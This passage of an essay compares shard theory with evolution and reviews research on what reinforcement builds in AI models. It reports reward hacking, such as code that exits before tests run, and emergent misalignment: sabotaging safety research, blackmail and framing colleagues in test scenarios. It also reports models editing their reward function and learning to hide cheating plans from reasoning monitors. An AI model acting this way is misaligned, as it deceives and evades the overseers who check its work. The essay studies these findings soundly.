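Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found drift of this kind on a huge scale. If most weights hardly affect the task, the distance the model travels should be about

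√(α² × d × T/N),

where d is the number of weights and T the number of updates. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, 100 updates per task) and a model of about 4 billion weights, the formula gives 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all of the movement was drift. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.00 and 1.84. Yet after training on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the two methods scored almost the same, 75.1% and 74.5%. Biologists know a similar process as genetic drift, in which variants that make no difference to fitness become common or rare by chance, and do so faster in small populations.

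Drift can damage what a model already knows. In the same experiments, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% under GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older ability declined by about 10% as training continued, even after the model had stopped improving at the new task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether such forgetting is inevitable, and finds that a small share of larger weight changes produces most of the benefit.

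Only one of these experiments bears on what the trained model aims at. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsense symbols, which scored well because they were short. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, although they earned about as much reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO can reinforce a single bad answer that happens to score well, whereas evolution strategies reinforce a cheat only if many slightly different copies of the model also score well with it.

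This fits Turner's view that the way credit is assigned affects what a reward builds, but the evidence comes from a single task with four runs per setting. A stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from cheating. Comparisons between the methods are not robust either. On Countdown, with the same 1.5-billion-weight model, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO.

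### Searching for a learning rule

*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method most like human evolution, in which one learning process designs another. A large population of agents, each playing its own game, learned by a shared rule, a neural network that started out random. The researchers measured how well the agents did and used gradients to adjust the rule so that future agents would learn better. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had already tried to discover whole update rules automatically in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

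Oh and colleagues found one version of the rule using 57 Atari games, then gave it to new agents in games not used in the search, where it also worked well. These agents inherited a way of learning but no knowledge of how to play, much as a baby inherits a brain that can learn but knows nothing about juice pouches.

The search was for a learning rule, and the agents still got their rewards from the games. In earlier experiments with thirsty animals, Singh, who also worked on this project, kept the learning rule fixed and searched for the best rewards. Genes supply both the rewards and the way of learning, so human evolution combines the two searches.

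The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning the researchers left for the search to determine. Some of these came to carry information about large future rewards and about how varied the agent's future choices would be. Natural selection could likewise have given brains useful internal signals that aren't rewards. But the outer search and the agents both used the games' scores, so the experiment can't show what happens when an outer process selects for something different from what the inner reward reinforces.

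| Training method | What the scores change | Closest counterpart in nature |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | A network that starts out random | Reward shaping a baby's values |
| Reinforcement learning on a language model | A network that has already learned from text | Reward shaping an adult's values |
| Evolution strategies | A whole network, through random variation | Selection on animals that can't learn |
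| Search for a learning rule | The rule by which new agents learn | Selection shaping how brains learn |

### What Turner's argument predicts

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* applies to methods in the first two rows of the table. He expects reward to strengthen whatever the network was computing beforehand, as in the example of the baby and the juice, so the same reward can build different motives.

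One objection is that training should favour networks that want reward, because it selects for networks that get a lot of it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a network earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training also favours networks that go towards red objects. One commenter suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm pushes towards, which is reward, from what the trained network pushes towards, which could be something else.

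If Turner is right, a network's motives should depend on what it was computing when it was rewarded, so the same behaviour could produce different motives. These motives should show mostly in situations that resemble training, and pursuing the reward signal itself shouldn't be the main one.

Early evidence came from small networks playing games. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the networks often ran past it to the right-hand end. A network can therefore earn perfect reward in training while learning something other than what its trainers intended. But almost any theory would predict this result, because nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

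In 2023 Turner and others studied the inside of a network from the same research, which had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by editing those parts. This is better evidence for shards, because two influences on the network's decisions seemed to vary in strength with the context. But the network was small and could only solve mazes.

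### The same cheating under different instructions

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that quits before the tests can run. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in coding tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The team largely prevented it by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

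Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-weight model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about ways to cheat. They then trained it with GRPO. To see whether the effects spread, they put the trained models in invented situations. In one, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, the AI could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI.

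Only the models that learned to hack became more misaligned. When models were told that hacking counted as good behaviour in this case, they still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to.

This is some of the best evidence for Turner's argument. The tests and rewards were the same, and both models learned to cheat, but they developed different dispositions. A simple explanation is that one model was disobeying instructions, or at least doing what it took to be wrong, while the other was following instructions. Reward strengthened whichever of these each model was doing.

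But Turner's argument doesn't explain why cheating on a programming test should lead to blackmail. If reward strengthens the computations that produced the cheating, one might expect the model to cheat on tests but otherwise stay the same. Another explanation is that people who cheat in the model's training text often do other bad things too, so rewarding cheating could make the model act more like that kind of character. Telling the model that cheating is allowed would prevent this because cheating would no longer be a sign of bad character. Other researchers have found features inside language models that correspond to misaligned characters and affect how far misalignment spreads. Shard theory can accommodate this if reward strengthens a character the model can already imitate, but it didn't predict that such narrow training would have such broad effects.

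Changing the instructions doesn't always help. According to Jose and Stastny, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work on other models and found no measurable benefit.

### Why permission can weaken the lesson

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that instructions work better if they strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training starts. This may be partly because a model learns less from being rewarded for something it would have done anyway.

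The REINFORCE rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's chance of hacking is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(h + 5M)),

where M is 1 if the instructions permit hacking and 0 if they don't, and h is its general tendency to hack. If h starts at −2, the model hacks 12% of the time without permission and 95% of the time with it. With α and R equal to 1, each rewarded hack raises h by 1 − p. One hack without permission raises h by 0.88, so the model's rate of hacking without permission rises from 12% to 25%. One hack with permission raises h by only 0.05, and the rate without permission stays at about 12%.

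A model with permission also hacks about eight times as often, which partly offsets this. Averaged over all attempts, including those that earn nothing, h still rises less than half as fast at the start as it does without permission. This explains why permission might keep hacking from spreading to situations where nobody has allowed it, but it doesn't explain the effect on blackmail. The explanation follows from the learning rule alone, so someone could accept it and reject the rest of shard theory.

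### When stated beliefs don't help

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before reinforcement by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, defended this opinion in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably. They then gave it the same reinforcement as before, with no special instructions.

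The model that had seen the documents became more misaligned than one that hadn't. On a scale where higher scores mean worse behaviour, its individual runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers. The ranges didn't overlap, but one group had only four runs and the other had five.

This is awkward for shard theory. If a model sincerely thinks that hacking is helpful, we would expect rewarding it for hacking to strengthen helpful thoughts, as it seemed to when the instructions gave permission. A defender could answer that the model approved of hacking only when asked, and was thinking about other things while writing code. That may be true, but without a way to find out what a model is computing when it earns a reward, the theory can be made to fit either result afterwards.

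Beliefs from documents did affect a model's behavior in another experiment. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. When this model learned to hack, it appealed to consequences much more often in its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that it is easier to give a model a new association than to break one it learned from vast amounts of text. However, they tested only one model and used far less text than its original training did.

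The result suggests how to adapt Pope and Turner's account of the baby to language models. The baby formed her idea of juice and her desire for it at roughly the same time. A language model already has many associations when reinforcement begins, so what reinforcement builds depends on those associations as well as on what is rewarded.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner tested the theory differently, by training a model only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They instructed it to pass the tests even if that meant writing code to suit the incorrect one, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then discarded every answer in which it cheated, replaced the original instructions with neutral ones, and trained the model on the remaining answers.

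After training on honest answers with changed instructions, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as it did after ordinary training on answers that all involved cheating. Training on honest answers without changing the instructions made it cheat less.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. It mentioned the tests in about half of these passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32%, even though the final programs were honest. The effect also appeared in other OpenAI models trained on the same answers, so it can't be entirely due to the way a model sometimes picks up traits from the outputs of a model with the same origins, even when nothing in the text shows those traits.

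Turner counted this as a success for the idea that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. It is also a problem for the view that correct final answers guarantee good training. But it is weaker support for shard theory in particular, because the model learned by imitating text that included reasoning about how to pass tests, and most theories would predict more reasoning of that kind afterwards. Some readers made this point when the study appeared. The researchers weren't very surprised by the direction of the effect, but they were surprised that it could outweigh a training set with no cheating in it. The set had only 146 examples, and they didn't claim that the effect explains why the most capable models cheat.

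Azarbal and others have also used the method in reverse. They have a model write answers under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then reinforce those answers under more permissive instructions. They want the model to behave well even when nobody has told it to.

### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

According to shard theory, learned influences should become active in contexts like those in which they formed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found examples of this in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison while the rest were harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, but none when asked the same thing about a road trip.

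In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to put its answer in a format used in programming, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. Training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either.

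These models learned from examples rather than rewards, so they are not a test of what reinforcement builds. We would also expect any learner that picks up on patterns to depend on context, and in the recipes, fish perfectly predicted poison. But the fish cue also led to other kinds of bad advice, which needs more explanation and again suggests that the model had learned to act like a certain character, but only in some settings.

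The same experiments show a limit of inoculation prompting. The models seemed well behaved under ordinary instructions, but instructions that resembled the ones from training could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had similarly found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model trained this way would misbehave when told it was evil. The effect was weaker but still present when Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Inoculation therefore seems to tie some of the bad behaviour to particular instructions rather than prevent the model from learning it.

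### Do models want reward?

Turner says people use the term "reward hacking" for two different things. The first is finding an unintended way to do well at a task, as when a model writes a program to suit a faulty test. The second is wanting reward itself, which would lead a model to prefer a higher score with the task undone to a lower score with it finished. Only the second would count against his view that models don't want reward, and he thinks nearly all the cheating researchers have seen is of the first kind.

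Anthropic tested something closer to the second kind in 2024. Its researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. By Turner's count, the models did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This supports his prediction, though a model could want reward and still leave the function alone, for instance because it didn't expect the change to work.

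Models sometimes write about their graders. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a model planning in its written reasoning to get round the tests it had to pass. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without mentioning its plans. So the absence of such thoughts isn't good evidence that a model is honest. Writing about getting a higher reward isn't clear evidence that a model wants reward either, as Turner points out. The model might mean only that it is trying to do well, or it might be repeating how AI systems talk in the text it has read.

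He now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward than he did in 2022, partly because their training data includes many stories in which intelligent machines seek it. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that does this on its own. He says he would be proved wrong by a model that, trained in the usual way and without instructions to maximize reward, tries to influence the reward signal itself and chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task.

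## Mistakes that come from treating the two as one

Yudkowsky's shards are products of selection, while Pope and Turner's are products of reward, so the shared word "shard" makes questions about the two easy to confuse. Asking whether a language model wants reward is like asking whether people want to wirehead, and neither question is about fitness. The mistake is often only one word or one step in an argument, but it can change what someone concludes about people or AI.

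### "Evolution gave us our shards"

A commenter on shard theory wondered whether the brain's reward circuitry might consist of "evolutionary shards", formed in pursuit of maximum fitness. The commenter called this highly speculative, but the idea has some merit, because selection for fitness produced rewards for things other than fitness, just as those rewards lead people to value things other than reward.

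Shard theory defines a shard by how it formed. In both CHAI's summary and Pope and Turner's own definition, reinforcement events form shards, so nothing that genes build without reinforcement can be one. If genes give babies a fear of loud noises, that fear is an evolved drive, however strongly it affects what they do. The sugar circuit, which issues rewards, isn't a shard either, because reinforcement didn't build it.

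Saying that evolution installed the shards reverses shard theory's main claim, which *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes as the view that people learn their values from scratch. One argument for this view is that people value things that didn't exist while their ancestors were evolving, such as photographs of their own past. But photographs, like the music of Bach, might happen to satisfy an evolved liking, in this case perhaps for familiar faces.

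Byrnes could accept something close to the sentence "evolution gave children a shard for obeying adults", since his model includes innate social instincts. Pope and Turner would have to write instead that evolution gave children certain rewards, and that children learn to obey adults when obeying leads to those rewards.

### "Humans are inner misaligned"

Alignment researchers call a learned system inner misaligned if it pursues something other than the criterion that selected or trained it. Both fitness and the brain's rewards shaped human beings, so calling humans inner misaligned can mean that they pursue something other than fitness or something other than reward.

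In an early forum comment, Pope wrote that human values are an inner alignment failure with respect to both evolution and the brain's reward system, since people neither optimize for inclusive genetic fitness nor wirehead. He found this encouraging because, as far as anyone knows, only such a failure has ever produced human values. He thought researchers should therefore ask how to bring about one that leads to values people could accept.

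A reader objected that a gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, but we shouldn't expect the second bullet to hit the first. Turner agreed that if the gun stood for evolution, most of its bullets would miss human values. He was more interested in how a person's reward system leads to that person's values.

The reader then asked which of these they meant, having assumed it was evolution because it wasn't clear what would define the intended goal for an individual. Turner replied that he meant the reward signals in a person's brain. Many people aren't hedonists, so in his view they are unaligned with their own reward system.

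This didn't satisfy the reader, who pointed out that selection favoured reward signals for their effects on how people actually behaved, not for what people would have done if they had maximized those signals. Calling people misaligned with reward would require some reason to think that human learning tends towards maximizing it, and the reader saw none. Turner thought the objective of a reward circuit was simply to maximize its own activation.

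Calling people "misaligned" suggests they have fallen short of something, but selection may have left people with values that depart from reward because people with such values had more descendants. Most people would refuse to wirehead, and one can say so without calling them misaligned.

A behaviour can also match one standard and fail the other:

| Behaviour | Helps fitness? | Brings reward? |
|---|---|---|
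| A hungry ancestor eats a ripe apple | Yes | Yes |
| Someone in a rich country eats ice cream every day | Probably not | Yes |
| Someone refuses to wirehead | Probably | No |
| Someone who has learned to like licking cold things licks a frozen metal pole | No | No |

The ice cream and pole examples come from a later argument between Pope and his critics. Pope said that liking ice cream isn't a failure of learning, because the person ate it, got a reward and became more likely to eat it again. A critic answered that the ice cream example had always been about fitness, and offered the pole as a case where the learning itself goes wrong. Both were right about ice cream, Pope as a matter of learning and the critic as a matter of fitness.

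People who say that humans are inner misaligned could usually say one of two clearer things: "Most people don't try to maximize their fitness", or "Most people wouldn't maximize their brain's reward even if they could."

### "An AI's reward is like fitness"

Reward trains an AI's network much as sugar trains a baby's brain, so if anything corresponds to fitness, it is what the developers hoped to get when they chose the reward. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution instead treats what the AI is trained on as the counterpart of fitness.

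One commenter imagined a developer, Alice, who wants an AI that will make her money. She rewards it for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Alice's wish for money corresponds to fitness, her reward rule corresponds to the sugar circuit, and whatever the AI comes to want corresponds to the baby's desire for juice.

Two things could go wrong. First, the rule might reward something Alice doesn't want. Another commenter expected a very capable AI to take control of the account, which could keep the balance rising while Alice got nothing. Second, the AI might come to care about something that merely went along with a rising balance during training, such as closing sales. Anyone who treats the reward as fitness is likely to overlook the first problem, because that comparison leaves out the difference between what Alice wants and what her rule rewards.

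What we should expect from an AI also depends on whether we compare its reward to fitness or to sugar. Suppose a company rewards a customer service AI for high ratings. If ratings are like fitness, the AI might end up wanting things as remote from ratings as Bach is from reproduction. If they are like sugar, we would expect it to want things that earned good ratings, such as solving people's problems or flattering them. Pope similarly argued that for an AI to pick up a bad habit the way people pick up a liking for ice cream, it would have to show the habit in training and be rewarded for it. His critic replied that developers may well reward bad habits, because they choose a simple reward instead of a correct one.

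The same critic suggested a comparison in which training does correspond to evolution, where a finished language model's training is like the history of a species and the text it is currently reading is like a lifetime. This makes some sense for a model whose weights no longer change but which still picks things up during a conversation. It also means that a language model did most of its learning by prediction in its evolutionary past, whereas people learn by prediction during their lives.

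It is safer to compare an AI's reward during training to the brain's reward for sugar than to fitness. The nearest thing to fitness is the developers' aim.

### "Our values are complicated, so our genes must specify a lot"

A heritable trait can still be learned. When a reader argued from twin studies that genes hardcode part of the variation in people's biases, Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which seems to be heritable although our ancestors faced little selection for it.

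The same problem comes up when people count innate drives by listing feelings. In one forum exchange, a commenter attributed fairness, guilt, pride, revenge, affection and several other social feelings to a suite of innate reactions. Another thought that far fewer innate parts were needed. Revenge, for example, could be what people plan when they are angry, so it would need innate anger and an ability to plan but no circuit of its own. The first commenter accepted that one reaction might underlie several of these feelings, but doubted that a single simple theory would cover them all. Disgust alone may involve two slightly different innate reactions, with different facial expressions.

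The list of feelings can't settle this. Suppose genes supply ten rewards, and experience can attach each one to any of a thousand people, places and activities. That makes 10,000 possible attachments, although the genes specified only ten rewards. A small innate difference could also have large effects. Turner imagines a version of you whose brain had swapped its rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders. That person might keep different pets, hang different pictures and want to protect different habitats. (Turner thinks the two of you would mostly get along, and could agree to leave part of the galaxy to bunnies and part to spiders.)

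Many evolutionary psychologists reason that when part of the mind does something useful and is too complex to have arisen by chance, it must be an adaptation or a by-product of one. People sometimes forget the by-products. Reading is complex and useful, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. Even if reading had mattered to everyone throughout that time, a gene variant with a 1% advantage would have spread only from 1% of the population to about 7%. People read by using abilities that evolved for other purposes, along with years of practice.

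The genetic part may still be complex. Experiments found that monkeys learn to fear snakes much more easily than flowers, which suggests that some innate machinery is quite specific. The complexity of adult values alone couldn't have shown this, because either genes or experience could have supplied most of that complexity.

### "Everyone has this shard, and it won't change"

Nearly every adult in a rich country can read, so people could easily mistake reading for part of human nature. *Beyond Newton* criticises cognitive scientists for assuming they study human universals, and cites research on literacy as a glaring counterexample.

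Evolved drives are widely shared, so "people like sweet things" is a fair generalisation, but learned shards can differ greatly from person to person. Turner suggests that someone might be reluctant to take COVID tests because an earlier test came back positive. Another person with the same evolved rewards might take one every week without minding. Even a shard that almost everyone has may be common only because people have had similar experiences.

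People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a learned value must be easy to change. A commenter used shard theory to explain why grief keeps returning for months after a partner dies. Many different shards involved the partner, perhaps ones for cooking, walking the dog and Sunday mornings, and each has to adjust. A fear of spiders might last even longer if the person always leaves the room before finding out that the spider is harmless.

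The claim "Humans have a shard for sugar" conflates two facts. A more accurate version is "Almost everyone is born liking sweetness, and this woman has also learned to look for apple juice in foil pouches."

### Pieces of what?

None of our ancestors wanted fitness itself, so there was no such desire to splinter or copy, and combining the likings for sugar, sex and company wouldn't produce one. Two images in *Thou Art Godshatter* can suggest otherwise. Yudkowsky pictures a single goal that splintered into human desires, and he writes that selection's criterion "did not successfully quine", borrowing a term for a program that prints its own code.

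Learned shards fit the picture even less well. In the exchange about misalignment, Turner imagined someone whose brain rewards sugar when they are hungry. They will learn to like whatever their only source of sweetness is, whether that is lollipops, chocolate or a device that stimulates their taste buds electrically. The reward function is the same each time, so a liking for lollipops can't be a piece of it. The reward produces different likings depending on which sources of sweetness are available.

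Turner does call shards pieces of a whole, but he means a whole that may form later, if a person's shards settle into a single utility function. He said that many minds made of shards would probably end up this way, and called this a fairly mild claim because he thinks of a utility function as a measure that an agent makes for its own use. The utility function would be made from shards that already existed, as a couple's household budget is made from what each of them already wanted.

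Without the image of broken pieces, the claim about godshatter is that selection for fitness produced many drives, none of which is part of a wish for fitness. The claim about shards is that reward builds many shards, none of which is part of the reward function.

### Adaptation-executers and shard-executors

Pope and Turner, with the term "value shard-executors", and Tooby and Cosmides, with "adaptation-executers", both deny that a creature pursues the criterion that shaped it. A baby drinking juice executes an adaptation when the sugar on her tongue triggers a reward, and a shard when she turns around to look for another pouch.

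The slogans differ on what happens when a behaviour stops serving its old criterion. *Adaptation Executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's next sentence, which begins "Natural selection cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation". In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky compares an adaptation to a cross-head screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when someone needs to turn a slotted screw.

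Reward does respond to the individual, as it did when the berries turned bland. If the juice company replaces its juice with something bitter, the baby will probably stop reaching for the pouch after enough sips. Her shard changes only after she tastes the new juice, and only if she keeps drinking it. "People execute shards as they execute adaptations" is therefore true of a single moment but misleading about a whole childhood, during which reward can change the shards.

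A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the older slogan confuses how something works with why, since Deep Blue maximized its chances at chess by executing instructions. Executing and maximizing are indeed compatible. But Deep Blue judged each new position by how good it was for winning, so it could play well in positions nobody had seen before, whereas a taste bud doesn't judge a new food by its effect on fitness. Both slogans are claims about unfamiliar situations, where a creature that executes old responses would behave differently from one that pursues the criterion.

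### The wish to stay alive

The desire to stay alive looks like a typical evolved drive, since almost everyone has it and survival usually helped our ancestors reproduce. Yet Yudkowsky doesn't list it among the human desires in *Thou Art Godshatter*, and commenters have explained it in at least three ways.

One commenter described the possibility that selection gave people rewards that make them want to live as an end in itself, and imagined such a person saying, "I dunno, I just love being alive." Another commenter explained the wish to live by means-end reasoning, and thought that people find death terrible as soon as they learn about it because it leaves them with no power to do anything. The first commenter conceded the point and switched to the example of bodily injury, where both explanations clearly apply. People avoid injury because it hurts, but someone might also skip a risky afternoon's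 fun to avoid missing a big game on Sunday.

Turner's theory allows another explanation, in which a means becomes an end. Someone who has spent years avoiding danger for the sake of their work or family may come to value staying alive even when they aren't thinking about either, which would make this value a learned shard.

Miller and another commenter used "fear of death" to mean different things. Miller defended the evolutionary explanation with the example of jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them. Miller thought these eyes hardcode a fear of death. The other commenter replied that he had been talking about the conscious fear that people learn from their culture, which covers far more dangers than any set of innate alarms. That learned fear can lead people to take pills for high blood pressure, which an innate alarm for predators would not.

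The explanations predict different behaviour. When a woman gasps for air after holding her breath, her reaction is an evolved response that doesn't require a concept of death and would be much the same in any culture. If she takes blood pressure pills so that she can see her granddaughter grow up, she is reasoning about means and ends, and we would expect her to care less about the pills if nothing she wanted depended on living longer. If she still wanted to live, without pain or fear driving her and without any further aim, she would value life for its own sake. That value could come from an evolved reward or from a lifetime of experience, and we couldn't tell which from the wish alone.

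Means-end reasoning probably explains most of the deliberate wish to stay alive, and why the wish is so common without any gene for it. But it doesn't explain gasping for air, and it doesn't easily explain why some people who have lost everything they cared about still want to live.

Evolution gave people alarms such as pain and breathlessness. Most people also want to live because their other aims require it, and some value being alive for itself. The sentence "Evolution gave us a shard for survival" obscures these differences.

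### Questions to ask of a sentence about shards

- What changed, the genes in a population or one individual's brain? If it was the genes, the sentence is about an evolved drive.
- Which signal did the shaping? Surviving descendants and a sweet taste are very different kinds of feedback.
- If the sentence says that something went wrong, did the result depart from fitness, from reward, or from what a developer wanted?
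- Would someone with the same genes but a different childhood have this shard too?
- Has anyone tested how much of it is innate, or is the writer judging by how complicated or common it is?
- If the shard is a piece of something, what is the whole, and did it exist before the piece did?
- Would the sentence still be true with "evolved drive" or "learned shard" in place of "shard"? If it is true of only one, that is the term to use.
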